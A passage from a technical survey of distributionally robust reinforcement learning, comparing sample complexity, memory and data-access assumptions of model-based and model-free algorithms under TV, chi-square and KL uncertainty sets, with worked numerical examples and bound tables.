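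A single sample gives unbiased estimates of the two expectations in this ratio, but not of the ratio itself. The algorithm therefore keeps a running average of each expectation, uses both averages to update η, and uses η and the second average to update the Q-value. This requires storing four numbers per state-action pair instead of two. The averages must adapt fastest and the Q-values slowest, so that the quantities each update depends on have nearly settled. The paper proves that the Q-values converge to the optimal robust values in the limit, but it gives no convergence rate. The denominator also approaches zero when a transition is deterministic and η is close to the next state's value.

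Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning*, remove the square root with the identity

√z = min over u > 0 of { z/(2u) + u/2 }

Applying it to the χ² formula moves the expectation back outside, so a single transition again gives unbiased estimates of the slopes. The new variable u is a rescaled version of the old multiplier λ, and substituting u = 2λ√(1+σ) recovers the dual with both multipliers. The slopes therefore still grow without bound as u approaches zero. Mandal and colleagues keep u above a fixed floor ℓ and show that this lowers the worst-case expectation by at most √(1+σ)ℓ/2. With σ = 0.1 and ℓ = 0.1, the reduction is at most about 0.05 per step.

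Their algorithm also returns to a double loop, holding the values fixed for a block of the trajectory while it learns η and u. The trajectory length sufficient for accuracy ε grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies it by 64. But the guarantee holds for a stated radius, and it applies whether the Q-values, η and u are stored in tables or approximated by weighted sums of features. With features, the algorithm reaches accuracy ε only if they can represent all three quantities closely enough.

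### Experiments on a ten-state chain

Yang and colleagues tested their approach on a chain with ten states and two actions, at γ = 0.9. They varied λ from 0.5 to 10, ran the inner loop for 10, 50 or 100 steps, and repeated the runs with 100 random seeds. These inner loops are far shorter than the bound, which at λ = 0.5 and ε = 1 is 4 million inner steps per update, 40,000 times the longest loop they ran.

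The error grew when λ was small, even though a smaller λ makes the adversary stronger and pushes the values closer together, which should leave less room for error. As λ approaches zero, the adversary always picks the worst possible next state. If it can reach the same worst state from everywhere, the values of any two states differ by at most one step's reward. At λ = 10, they can differ by up to 10.

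The size of the gradients explains the reversal. At γ = 0.9, the largest slope a single sample can produce rises from 2 at λ = 10 to 21 at λ = 0.5. After the same number of inner steps, the dual variable is therefore likely to leave a larger shortfall in the target, which the Q-learning updates accumulate over the effective horizon. The χ² bound also grows as λ falls, by a factor of 400 between λ = 10 and λ = 0.5. Keeping the same accuracy at small λ requires longer inner loops.

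The largest problem Yang and colleagues tested was this chain. Its full transition kernel has only 200 entries and the two tables together have 40, so the experiment could not show whether saving memory is worth the extra samples. *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* also tests a neural-network version on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and LunarLander, where it lands a spacecraft.

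## Model-free methods based on random batches and resampling

Gradient methods spread the search for the dual variable over many updates. Another group of model-free algorithms solves the dual problem from scratch at each update, using a batch of next states that the learner then discards. The obstacle is that plug-in estimates are biased upward.

*Distributionally Robust Q-Learning* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) removed this bias with multilevel Monte Carlo, which starts from a biased estimate based on few samples and adds a correction computed from a randomly chosen number of samples. The algorithm converges in the limit, but the expected number of samples per update is infinite. Wang, Si and colleagues made that number finite by changing one parameter, which led to the first sample complexity bound for model-free robust learning.

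### Correcting the bias with batches of random size

To estimate the worst-case expectation for one state-action pair under a KL set, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Draw a random level N, which equals n with probability g(1−g)ⁿ, for a fixed g between 0 and 1.
2. Request 2^(N+1) next states from the generative sampler.
3. Solve the dual on the whole batch, on its odd-numbered samples and on its even-numbered samples. Let Δ be the result for the whole batch minus the average of the results for the two halves.
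4. Return V(s′₁) + Δ / (g(1−g)^N), where s′₁ is the first next state in the batch.

The estimate then takes the place of the sampled next-state value in an ordinary Q-learning update.

In the three-outcome example (values 10, 6 and 0, nominal probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1), take a KL set of radius 0.1 and suppose N = 0 and the two samples are worth 10 and 0. Each half contains one sample, so its dual solution is that sample's value, and the halves average 5. The dual on the whole batch gives 2.80, so Δ is −2.20. With g = 5/8, level 0 has probability 5/8, and dividing Δ by this gives −3.52. The estimate adds this to the value of the first sample, so it is 6.48 if the sample worth 10 came first and −3.52 if the sample worth 0 did.

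A single estimate can therefore fall below every possible value, but the estimates are correct on average. Dividing each correction by the probability of drawing its level cancels that probability in the average, so every level contributes its full average correction. At level n, the average correction is the change in the average plug-in estimate when the batch grows from 2ⁿ to 2^(n+1) samples. In the example, the plug-in estimate averages 8.2 with one sample and 7.59 with two, so the average correction at level 0 is −0.61. Adding the average corrections at all levels to 8.2 gives the limit for an infinitely large batch, which is the true worst case of 6.63.

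The choice of g balances cost against noise. The average batch size is 2g/(2g−1), which is finite only if g is above ½. A larger g makes big batches rarer, but it also magnifies their corrections, because the algorithm divides by a smaller probability. The corrections themselves shrink quickly. The frequencies in the whole batch are the average of those in the two halves, so errors proportional to the errors in the frequencies cancel. What remains is of order 1/2ⁿ, and the variance of the estimate is then roughly a sum of terms

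(1/4)ⁿ / (1−g)ⁿ

which is finite only if g is below ¾. Liu and colleagues chose g below ½, whereas Wang, Si and colleagues use 5/8, which gives an average of five next states per update.

### What rare transitions cost

Wang, Si and colleagues prove that the expected number of samples sufficient for accuracy ε is of order

SA / ( σ⁴ p_min⁶ (1−γ)⁵ ε² )

At γ = 0.9, ε = 1, σ = 0.01 and p_min = 0.02, this is about 1.6 × 10²³ samples per state-action pair, whereas ordinary Q-learning needs about 10,000.

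Some dependence on p_min is expected, as with an estimated kernel, because most batches miss rare outcomes. With g = 5/8, fewer than 1% of batches contain 64 or more samples. When such a batch contains a failure of probability 0.02, the algorithm multiplies the correction by more than 200, so the information arrives in rare, large jumps. The factor of σ⁴ is harder to justify, because the bound grows without limit as the radius shrinks, even though the robust problem approaches the ordinary one. Wang, Si and colleagues expected a better proof to remove this factor.

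The theorem also requires 1 − e^(−σ) to be at most p_min/2, which keeps the dual smooth. For the customer-service agent's live query, with p_min = 0.02, this condition limits the radius σ to about 0.01. The guarantee covers a fall in the success rate from 98% to 95.7%, but not to 70%.

The experiments suggest that the method works beyond this limit. In an inventory problem with eight stock levels and uniformly distributed demand, p_min is 1/8, so the theorem allows a radius of about 0.065. Wang, Si and colleagues used 0.5, and their algorithm still converged over 300 runs. It also needed fewer samples to reach a given error than the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, whose sample count jumped whenever it drew a very large batch. On the four-state MDP that is hard for ordinary Q-learning, the error after a fixed number of updates grew with about the square of the effective horizon. This corresponds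 to a sample complexity that grows with the fourth power of the horizon, compared with the fifth power in the bound.

### Fixed batches and variance reduction

*Sample Complexity of Variance-reduced Distributionally Robust Q-learning* replaces the random batch size with a fixed one, which introduces some bias. Its simpler algorithm draws n next states for each state-action pair, solves the dual on them, makes one Q-learning update and discards the batch. The bias shrinks as 1/n, so large enough batches keep it below the tolerance. At the settings above, with constants and logarithms omitted, the proof requires about 1,000 updates with 12.5 million samples per pair in each, or 12.5 billion samples per pair in total. The bound no longer depends on σ, and the power of p_min in it falls from six to three.

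Most of those samples go into estimating nearly the same quantity again and again, because the Q-table changes little from one update to the next. The variance-reduced algorithm divides learning into epochs to avoid this repetition. At the start of an epoch it stores the current table, Q̂, and estimates the robust target for Q̂ once, from a large batch. Write T_big(Q̂) for that estimate and T_small for estimates from the smaller batch drawn at each update. With learning rate α, the update is

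Q ← (1 − α) Q + α [ T_small(Q) − T_small(Q̂) + T_big(Q̂) ]

The first two terms in the brackets use the same small batch, so its errors largely cancel when Q is close to Q̂. The small batch is then needed only to estimate the difference between two similar targets. Each epoch halves the guaranteed error, and the large batch quadruples in size from one epoch to the next. This removes one factor of 1/(1−γ) from the bound.

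The tradeoff is a stricter limit on the radius, which must be below p_min/24. For the live query, this limit is about 0.0008, which covers a fall from 98% to 97.4%. The paper defends the limit by arguing that a stronger adversary would produce overly cautious policies and could rule out transitions that reflect physical constraints. This argument may hold for small modelling errors, but it leaves out the larger deployment shifts that motivate robust training.

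### Capping the batch size

Wang, Zou and Wang (2024), in *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis*, returned to random batches but capped the level. Above the cap, the algorithm uses a simpler estimate that needs fewer samples. The corrections then add up to the average plug-in estimate for the largest permitted batch, so some bias remains, but it falls exponentially as the cap rises.

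When g = ½, each level adds exactly one sample to the average batch size. If the highest level draws 1,024 samples, there are ten levels, so an update needs only about ten samples on average. The estimate still has the same mean as a plug-in estimate from 1,024 samples. It is much noisier, but Q-learning can average out the noise.

This algorithm also works for TV and χ² sets, and its bounds do not restrict the radius to a small multiple of p_min. The table compares the batch methods at γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and p_min = 0.02, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The first row uses σ = 0.01.

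| Method | Set | Order of samples per pair | Value | Radius covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random batches, no cap | KL | 1/(σ⁴p_min⁶(1−γ)⁵ε²) | 1.6 × 10²³ | up to 0.01 |
| Fixed batches | KL | 1/(p_min³(1−γ)⁵ε²) | 1.25 × 10¹⁰ | below 0.0008 |
| Fixed batches, variance reduction | KL | 1/(p_min³(1−γ)⁴ε²) | 1.25 × 10⁹ | below 0.0008 |
| Random batches, capped | KL | 1/(p_min²(1−γ)⁵ε²) | 2.5 × 10⁸ | any |
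| Random batches, capped | TV or χ² | 1/((1−γ)⁵ε²) | 100,000 | any |

Within its small range of radii, variance reduction has a better KL bound than the capped method whenever p_min exceeds 1−γ. These bounds may well improve, since Wang, Bastian and colleagues expect that their sharper analysis of KL sets for an estimated kernel can be adapted to model-free algorithms.

*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) had already used the capped estimator, which relies on the difference between a batch and its halves, for problems without a sequence of states. It bounded the estimator's noise for a χ² penalty, but showed that a similar bound can fail for the gradient of the χ²-constrained objective. This problem doesn't affect Q-learning, which needs only the objective's value. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025)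 also accepts a small bias to use fewer samples when the goal is long-run average reward.

### Turning a nominal sample into a worst-case sample

Like the double loop, all these batch methods need a generative sampler. For TV sets, Jiao and Li's algorithm can instead learn from a single trajectory, which supplies only one outcome per visit. The October 2026 version replaces some of the observed next states so that the states it uses follow the worst-case distribution instead of the nominal one.

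The worst TV kernel takes probability σ from the highest-value next states and gives it to the state with the lowest value, s_min. For one state-action pair and a fixed value table V, let τ be the threshold at which the top σ of probability ends:

P⁰(V(s′) > τ) < σ ≤ P⁰(V(s′) ≥ τ)

When the environment returns a next state x, the rule is:

- If V(x) is below τ, keep x.
- If V(x) is above τ, replace x with s_min.
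- If V(x) equals τ, replace x with s_min with probability [σ − P⁰(V(s′) > τ)] / P⁰(V(s′) = τ).

In the three-outcome example with σ = 0.1, the highest next-state value is 10, which occurs with probability 0.7. The threshold is therefore 10, and the rule redirects a next state of value 10 with probability 0.1/0.7 = 1/7. It always keeps a next state worth 6 or 0. If 0 is the lowest value in the whole table, the resulting probabilities of 10, 6 and 0 are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the average value is 7.2, which equals the worst case for this set.

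A larger radius lowers the threshold. At σ = 0.8, the rule redirects every next state worth 10, which uses 0.7 of the 0.8 budget. The remaining 0.1 is enough to redirect half of the next states worth 6, so the threshold is 6 and the average falls to 0.6.

The replacement changes only the learning target, and the agent continues from the state the environment returned. For a fixed table V, the target r + γV(x′) is an unbiased estimate of the robust target because V(x′), the value after the replacement, has the correct mean.

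### Finding the threshold by bisection

The threshold depends on nominal probabilities that the agent does not know. It is also the best η in the TV dual, since the slope of that dual with respect to η is P⁰(V(s′) > η) − σ. Jiao and Li therefore also estimate the dual variable, but by counting observations instead of taking gradient steps.

A small error in τ can cause a large error in the target. With a threshold of 9.99 instead of 10, the rule would redirect every next state worth 10, and the average would fall from 7.2 to 1.2. With a threshold of 10.01 it would redirect nothing, giving 8.2. Jiao and Li therefore estimate an interval from τ_L to τ_R. The rule keeps next states worth τ_L or less, redirects those worth more than τ_R, and redirects those in between with probability

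(σ − p̂_R) / (p̂_L − p̂_R)

where p̂_L and p̂_R are the estimated probabilities that the next state is worth more than τ_L and τ_R.

The interval initially runs from −0.1 to 1/(1−γ), just wide enough to include every possible value. For each state-action pair, the algorithm computes the fraction of the next N observed transitions that lead to a state with a value above the midpoint. If this fraction is at least σ, the midpoint becomes the new τ_L; if it is at most σ, the midpoint becomes the new τ_R. The process repeats until the interval is narrower than a set tolerance.

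At γ = 0.9, the first midpoint in the example is 4.95. About 90% of next states are worth more than that, so τ_L rises to 4.95. The interval now contains both 6 and 10, and redirecting a ninth of those next states gives an average of 7.29. The next midpoint is 7.475, which leaves only the value 10 in the interval. If the fraction of next states above this midpoint were 0.7, the redirection probability would be 1/7. With N = 100, the fraction might be 0.66 instead, which raises the redirection probability to 0.152 and lowers the average to 7.14.

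### Stages that hold the target values fixed

The threshold belongs to a particular value table, but Q-learning keeps changing the values. Jiao and Li divide the trajectory into stages and save a value table V_k at the end of stage k. During stage k, each observed transition does two jobs. The algorithm uses it to estimate the thresholds for V_{k−1}, and also to update the visited pair's Q-value with the older table V_{k−2}, whose thresholds it estimated in the previous stage:

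Q(s, a) ← (1 − α_k) Q(s, a) + α_k [ r(s, a) + γ V_{k−2}(x′) ]

Here x′ is the next state after the replacement rule is applied. Because of the two-stage delay, the algorithm never updates a Q-value using thresholds it is still estimating.

Each stage resembles one pass of robust value iteration on values from two stages earlier, so the error from the starting table is multiplied by about γ every two stages. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, with the constant from Jiao and Li's simulations, the formula gives about 144 stages. By then, the error remaining from the starting table is about 0.005.

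With a budget of a million steps and the same settings, the first stage takes 77% of the steps, and each later stage takes between about 1,400 and 1,800. In the first stage the older value table is all zeros, so the target contains only the immediate reward. This is wasteful, but only by a constant factor, because the later stages together still get a fixed share of the budget, up to logarithmic factors.

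The algorithm stores about a dozen numbers per state-action pair, including the Q-value, two sets of thresholds and the running counts, but it does not store the transition probabilities.

### Bounds and conditions

With a generative sampler, the number of samples sufficient for accuracy ε is of order

SA / ( ε² (1−γ)³ max{1−γ, σ} )

For radii σ up to 1−γ, the sample complexity bound is the same as for ordinary Q-learning. For larger radii it is smaller, because the TV adversary narrows the range of values. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the bound is 10,000 samples per state-action pair for σ = 0.1 and 2,000 for σ = 0.5. This is 1/(1−γ) times the best possible rate. Plain Q-learning has the same extra factor in ordinary MDPs, and Jiao and Li suggest that variance reduction might remove it here too.

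On a single trajectory, the sufficient number of steps is of order

1 / ( μ_min ε² (1−γ)³ max{1−γ, σ} ) + t_mix / ( μ_min (1−γ) )

If an agent visits 20 state-action pairs equally often, with γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and σ = 0.1, the first term is 200,000 steps and the second is 200 t_mix. For the gradient method of Yang and colleagues, with a χ² penalty, the bound was about 5 × 10²⁶.

However, the omitted logarithms multiply to about a million with a failure probability of 5%, ε = 0.5 and a million steps.

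The single-trajectory theorem assumes a fixed behaviour policy and needs the same coverage and mixing conditions as Yang and colleagues' theorem. The mixing time t_mix is the number of steps after which, from any start, the distribution over state-action pairs is within TV distance ¼ of its long-run distribution. To meet the coverage condition, the customer-service agent would have to read the backup sometimes, even if it usually queried the live database. A new client would also have to follow each finished one, because otherwise the agent would stay in the finished state and μ_min would be zero.

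The agent also needs a value for μ_min in advance, because the learning rates and the number of observations per bisection step depend on it. The theorem assumes the same radius for all pairs. The replacement rule also works with different radii, since each pair has its own threshold, but the range of values could then be larger, and so could the bound.

Jiao and Li tested the scaling on an MDP with two states and two actions. They looked for the smallest budget that brought at least 48 of 50 runs within 0.5 of the correct Q-values. As the effective horizon rose from 5 to 30, the budget grew roughly as the fourth power of the horizon at σ = 0.001 and as the third power at σ = 0.2, in line with the theorem. At γ = 0.95, the budget fell as σ rose from 0.1 to 0.6, and was roughly a constant plus a multiple of 1/σ. But both actions in this MDP have the same rewards and transitions, so the runs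 tested how accurately the algorithm learns values, not whether it finds a more robust policy.

### Why the rule works only for TV sets

The rule relies on two properties of the worst TV row. First, every state except s_min has at most its nominal probability, so the algorithm can produce the right frequencies by removing some of the observed next states. Second, all the removed probability goes to a single state, which the agent can look up in its value table. Contamination sets share these properties but need no threshold, because the algorithm can simply redirect every next state to s_min with probability R. Wang, Zou and Wang credit a 2021 paper by Wang and Zou with a model-free algorithm for those sets.

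The worst KL row in the three-outcome example is about (0.52, 0.24, 0.24). Both of the lower outcomes gain probability, so the algorithm would have to replace some of the next states worth 10 with states worth 6 and others with states worth 0. The correct split depends on how often those outcomes occur in the nominal environment. The algorithm also cannot send everything to s_min, because a KL set excludes any state that never follows the action in training. The worst χ² row at the same radius, roughly (0.57, 0.24, 0.18), has the same problem.

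An agent that discarded samples would not need to choose a replacement. For the KL row, it could keep every next state worth 0, about 49% of those worth 6 and about 31% of those worth 10, and these would follow the worst-case distribution. But the percentages depend on the best multiplier, λ ≈ 8.5. Finding λ requires averaging exponentials over all the next states, whereas finding the TV threshold requires only counting those worth more than a given value. Jiao and Li leave the extension to other sets as an open problem.

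## Comparing the two routes on samples, memory and access

Choosing between the two routes means weighing the number of samples against the available memory and the kind of access to the environment. The table gives the best upper bounds for each combination, without constants and logarithmic factors. The numbers are samples per state-action pair at γ = 0.99, σ = 0.1, ε = 1 and p_min = 0.02. In the online rows, the bounds are in episodes of H steps, and C is the largest factor by which a kernel in the uncertainty set can raise the chance of visiting a state.

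| Access | Set | Route | Order of the bound | Per pair | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative sampler | TV | Model-based | SA / ((1−γ)² max{1−γ, σ} ε²) | 10⁵ | up to S²A |
| Generative sampler | TV | Model-free | SA / ((1−γ)³ max{1−γ, σ} ε²) | 10⁷ | SA |
| Generative sampler | χ² | Model-based | SA [1 + max{σ, √σ}/(1−γ)] / ((1−γ)³ε²) | 3.3 × 10⁷ | up to S²A |
| Generative sampler | χ² | Model-free | SA / ((1−γ)⁵ε²) | 10¹⁰ | SA |
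| Generative sampler | KL, σ < 1 | Model-based | SA [1 + min{e^(σ/p_min), √σ/p_min, 1/p_min} + √σ/(1−γ)] / ((1−γ)³ε²) | 4.8 × 10⁷ | up to S²A |
| Generative sampler | KL | Model-free | SA / (p_min²(1−γ)⁵ε²) | 2.5 × 10¹³ | SA |
| Single trajectory | TV | Model-free | 1/(μ_min(1−γ)³ max{1−γ, σ} ε²) + t_mix/(μ_min(1−γ)) | – | SA |
| Single trajectory | χ² penalty | Model-free | [1/(μ_min⁹(1−γ)⁹ε³)] × [1/(1−γ)⁶ + t_mix³] | – | SA |
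| Online | TV, lowest robust value zero | Model-based | SA H² min{H, 1/σ} / ε² | – | up to HS²A |
| Online | χ², finite C | Model-based | C S³A H⁴ / ε² | – | up to HS²A |

With a generative sampler, the model-based bounds for TV and χ² sets come from Shi and colleagues, and the one for KL sets comes from Wang and colleagues. The χ² bound is in the sharper form that Wang and colleagues cite. Jiao and Li proved both model-free TV bounds. The model-free χ² and KL bounds apply to Wang, Zou and Wang's method, which uses capped random batches. Wang and colleagues list the model-free KL bound with only one factor of 1/p_min, which would lower the figure to 5 × 10¹¹.

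### Which bounds are comparable

The sample bound for TV sets is about 330 times smaller than the one for χ² sets, but the two bounds are for different problems. A radius of 0.1 allows different shifts under the two distances, and the best policies for the two sets can differ. Solving the TV problem with fewer samples doesn't help a designer who is worried about a shift that only the χ² set describes. Wang and colleagues call robust problems with different uncertainty sets "fundamentally different" for this reason. The penalised form has a penalty parameter λ instead of a radius, so its bounds are even harder to compare with the others.

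Upper bounds also depend on how good the proofs are. Within a few years, the model-free KL bound for the same problem improved from scaling with the sixth power of 1/p_min to scaling with the second.

Jiao and Li compare their single-trajectory TV bound with the bound for the χ² penalty, and note that the uncertainty sets differ. For an agent that visits 20 state-action pairs equally often, at γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the χ² bound is more than 10²¹ times the TV bound. That ratio reflects differences in the algorithm, the problem and the proof, so it is poor evidence that resampling outperforms gradient steps by anything like this factor.

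### The extra factor for TV sets

TV sets allow a fairer comparison because both routes have bounds for the same radius and the same sampler. The model-based bound is the best possible, and the model-free bound is larger by a factor of 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

The same factor separates plain Q-learning from planning in ordinary MDPs, where a proof using the four-state MDP described earlier shows that it is unavoidable. Jiao and Li only conjecture that it is unavoidable for robust MDPs. The existing proof does not directly cover their algorithm, even at a tiny radius, because it holds the target values fixed for a whole stage and plain Q-learning does not.

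Their simulations give the conjecture some support, since the growth in the number of samples needed exceeded the optimal rate by about one factor of the effective horizon. The test used two identical actions, the case in which taking a maximum over noisy estimates does the most harm. The simulations covered only one algorithm, so they can't rule out a better one.

A proof of the conjecture would not show that every model-free method is suboptimal. Wang and colleagues cite Q-learning-type algorithms that reach the optimal rate in ordinary MDPs. Chen and colleagues say it is an open question whether model-free methods can be optimal in all regimes without losing their memory advantage.

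Shi and colleagues' TV theorem bounds how much robust value the learned policy loses, whereas Jiao and Li's bounds the error in the Q-table. Acting on a Q-table with error e can lose up to 2e/(1−γ), or 200e at γ = 0.99. Guaranteeing a policy within 1 of the optimum this way requires a table error of at most 0.005, which multiplies the model-free sample requirement by 40,000. This conversion is probably very loose for most problems, but the gap between the two policy guarantees is still larger than the factor of 100.

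### How much memory a kernel needs

With a million states and 10 actions, a dense kernel has 10¹³ entries and a Q-table has 10⁷. At four bytes per entry, the kernel takes 40 terabytes, which is more than any ordinary computer can hold in memory. The Q-table takes 40 megabytes, which fits in a phone's memory.

However, a planner can store only the non-zero entries of the empirical kernel. After N draws for a state-action pair, its row has at most N of them, however many states exist. With N = 100, the whole kernel has at most 10⁹ non-zero entries, or about 8 gigabytes if each holds a four-byte state number and a four-byte count. With N = 10⁵, the table's figure for TV sets, the limit is 10¹² entries and 8 terabytes. Once N reaches a million, this limit no longer guarantees any saving over the dense kernel.

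The limit can be much lower when few next states are possible. If every action leads to at most five states, the kernel never has more than 5 × 10⁷ non-zero entries, regardless of N. Storing a state number and a count for each entry takes at most 10 numbers per pair. Jiao and Li's algorithm stores about a dozen per pair, so the model-free method saves no memory here. It saves a lot only when an action can lead to a great many states, for example when dozens of random quantities change at every step.

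The model-free route saves memory but needs more samples. For 10⁷ state-action pairs, the TV bounds give 10¹² samples for the model-based route and 10¹⁴ for the model-free one, ignoring constants. A simulator that produces a million transitions per second would need about 12 days for the model-based route and three years for the model-free one. The model-based route also needs time for planning, because every pass of value iteration reads the whole stored kernel. With 10¹² entries and the roughly 1,450 passes needed at γ = 0.99, planning takes more than 10¹⁵ operations. If each state-action pair has only five possible next states, it takes under 10¹¹ operations, which can be done in minutes.

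### Using a stored model again

A stored kernel can be reused for problems its owner did not foresee when collecting the data, which Chen and colleagues count as a notable advantage of the model-based approach. Suppose the customer-service company decides that an out-of-date answer is worth 0.5 instead of 0.8. With TV radii of 0.28 for the live query and 0.02 for the backup, the backup's robust value falls from 0.71 to 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.44, below the live query's 0.63. The planner can calculate this from the old transition estimates, without new queries, and switch the agent back to the live database.

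Stored draws can also be reused for a new radius or distance, provided there are enough for the most demanding problem. For TV radii of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 at γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the model-based route needs the most samples at the smallest radius, 10⁶ per pair, and can reuse them for the other two. Separate model-free runs would need 10⁸, 2 × 10⁷ and 10⁷ samples per pair, or 130 times as many in total. Starting each run from the previous Q-table would remove some of the initial error, but the new run would still have to average out its own sampling noise.

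A model-free learner could store its transitions and replay them, but it would then lose its memory advantage. When a generative sampler draws next states independently, their order carries no information about the kernel, so counting them preserves everything useful and takes no more space than the raw record. A learner that keeps its data might as well store the counts and use them to plan.

### States that training never visits

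Everything so far assumes that the learner can request samples from any state-action pair, or that a behaviour policy reaches every pair. In online learning, neither assumption holds. The agent chooses its own actions over episodes in the training environment and has to reach the informative states through its own exploration.

For robust learning this can be impossible. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove it in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, using an example with a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step and a bad state that gives none. In training, the agent starts in the good state and never leaves it, so it cannot learn which of two actions in the bad state gives a better chance of returning to the good one. That choice affects the robust value because a TV adversary can move the agent to the bad state.

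Suppose the two actions in the bad state have return probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the TV radius is 0.1 and an episode lasts three steps. A policy that would choose the better action in the bad state has a robust value of 2.79, and one that would choose the worse action has 2.75. The agent never visits the bad state during training, so it can't learn which action is better, even from a million episodes. A generative sampler would identify the better action with a few dozen samples.

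Lu and colleagues measure the failure by regret, which is how far the agent's policies fall short in robust value, summed over K episodes. In longer versions of the example, the regret of any algorithm is at least of order σHK, so it grows in proportion to the number of episodes and the agent never learns. Making the bad state reachable with probability 2^(−H) doesn't help much, because the agent then needs exponentially many episodes to reach it.

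They also identify a case in which online learning works. If the lowest robust value is zero, a TV adversary sends the agent to a state where it can earn nothing in the worst case, so there is nothing useful to learn there. The worst-case expectation then equals 1−σ times the lowest expectation over rows that raise no nominal probability by more than a factor of 1/(1−σ). In the three-outcome example (values 10, 6 and 0, nominal probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1), with σ = 0.1, the lowest expectation over those rows is 8.0, and 0.9 × 8.0 gives 7.2, as before. None of those rows gives any probability to a state that the action never leads to in training.

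Under this assumption, Lu and colleagues' algorithm estimates the kernel from its own episodes and adds a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions to encourage exploration. At H = 100, σ = 0.1 and ε = 1, it needs about 10⁵ episodes per state-action pair, a tenth as many as ordinary online learning. A task with an absorbing failure state that gives no reward satisfies the assumption, and Lu and colleagues apply the algorithm to an inventory problem of this kind. The assumption does not cover tasks in which the worst state is bad but recoverable, where an agent most needs to know what to do after something goes wrong.

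### Rare states under χ² and KL sets

χ² and KL adversaries cannot send the agent to a state that never follows an action in training, so the two-state example does not trouble them. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, argue that these sets are not affected by rarely visited states. For their algorithm, ORVIT, they state a χ² bound of order (1+σ)SAH⁴/ε² episodes without any assumption about coverage.

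That bound cannot hold for every MDP. Suppose the agent must pass through a chain of 60 states, and at each one it either moves on with probability one half or drops into a safe state that gives a reward of 1 per step. The chain ends in a fork, where one action leads to a state that gives a reward of ½ per step and the other to a state that gives none. The agent can learn which is which only by going there, but in training it reaches the fork about once in 10¹⁸ episodes, whatever it does.

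A χ² set of radius 1 lets the adversary raise each probability of one half to one. Because the safe state is the better outcome, the adversary sends the agent down the whole chain, and the policy's robust value depends entirely on its choice at the fork. With episodes of 120 steps, choosing at random there, with equal probabilities, loses about 15 in robust value. For ε = 10, the stated bound gives about 5 × 10⁸ episodes, ignoring constants, which is far too few to have reached the fork even once. The gap between the bound and the number of episodes needed to reach the fork grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

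*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* gives a more convincing account. Its bounds contain the visitation ratio C, which is 2⁶⁰ in this example. The paper proves that regret must grow at least as fast as √(CK) and that learning can become exponentially hard when C is unbounded. In a simulated MDP, the learned policies also got worse as C increased. C can still determine how hard the problem is even though, as Ghosh and colleagues fairly object, nobody knows it before training. The more recent *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) also assumes a limit on the mismatch between worst-case and nominal visits.

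The KL bound of Ghosh and colleagues does not conflict with the chain, because it contains a factor of exp(2H²), which is about 10⁸⁷ at H = 10. Their experiments are more encouraging. ORVIT had less robust regret than both an ordinary online method and the algorithm whose bound contains C in the Gambler's problem, where an agent bets on biased coin flips, and in Frozen Lake, where it crosses a slippery grid. Results on small games can show that a method is useful, but they don't test a guarantee for all MDPs.

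These online algorithms all store an estimated kernel. Ghosh and colleagues justify the memory this takes by arguing that model-free estimates are biased or inefficient. Jiao and Li's resampling rule avoids this problem for TV sets, but their theorem relies on a fixed behaviour policy for exploration.

### Planning only from the current state

An agent that has a simulator available when it acts can plan from its current state, take one action, and plan again, so it doesn't need values for every state. Monte Carlo tree search, used by the strongest Go programs of the 2010s, works this way. It simulates possible futures from the current state, builds a tree of the states it reaches, and runs more simulations for actions that look promising.

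*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) makes this search robust. For each action in the tree, the algorithm records the rewards and next states that the simulator returned, then computes the worst case over an uncertainty set around those frequencies. Both the rewards and the transitions can be uncertain. The algorithm values a state by taking a power mean of its actions' values, weighted by how often it tried each action. If three quarters of its tries went to an action worth 8 and the rest to one worth 4, the ordinary mean is 7, while a power mean with exponent 8 gives 7.7, which is closer to the value of the better action.

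After n simulations, the error in the value of the current state is of order 1/√n, the same rate as ordinary tree search. Memory use depends on the size of the search, not on S, since 10,000 simulations of depth 50 create at most 500,000 nodes even if the environment has billions of states. The 1/√n rate omits factors that depend on the depth and the number of actions. The agent also has to repeat the search at every decision. Each search stops at a fixed depth and estimates the remaining value with a simple policy. At γ = 0.99 and a depth of 100, discounting multiplies that estimate by 0.37, so errors in it still affect the result.

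Dam and colleagues found that robust search outperformed standard search in the Gambler's problem and Frozen Lake when the real environment differed from the simulator. In both games, the simulator can reach the states that matter. But in the two-state example of Lu and colleagues, a search from the good state would never add the bad state to its tree, so it could not estimate which action leads back to the good state.

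## Why the tabular guarantees do not carry over to neural policies

A neural policy replaces the table with a network that computes Q-values or action probabilities from a fixed set of parameters, even for states it did not encounter in training. This lets an agent act in environments with far too many states to list. But changing one parameter changes the outputs for many states at once, whereas the tabular proofs rely on a separate entry for every state-action pair. Chen and colleagues call a full understanding of the tabular case a first step towards function approximation. Results beyond the tabular case need new assumptions, most of which are hard to check for a deep network.

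### Bounds that count states

The sample bounds for a generative sampler grow in proportion to SA. A screen described by 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ possible states, so collecting even one sample from each is infeasible. The bounds for a single trajectory replace SA with 1/μ_min, which is at least as large. The KL bounds also contain 1/p_min. If the next state varies continuously, no single outcome has positive probability, and these bounds become infinite.

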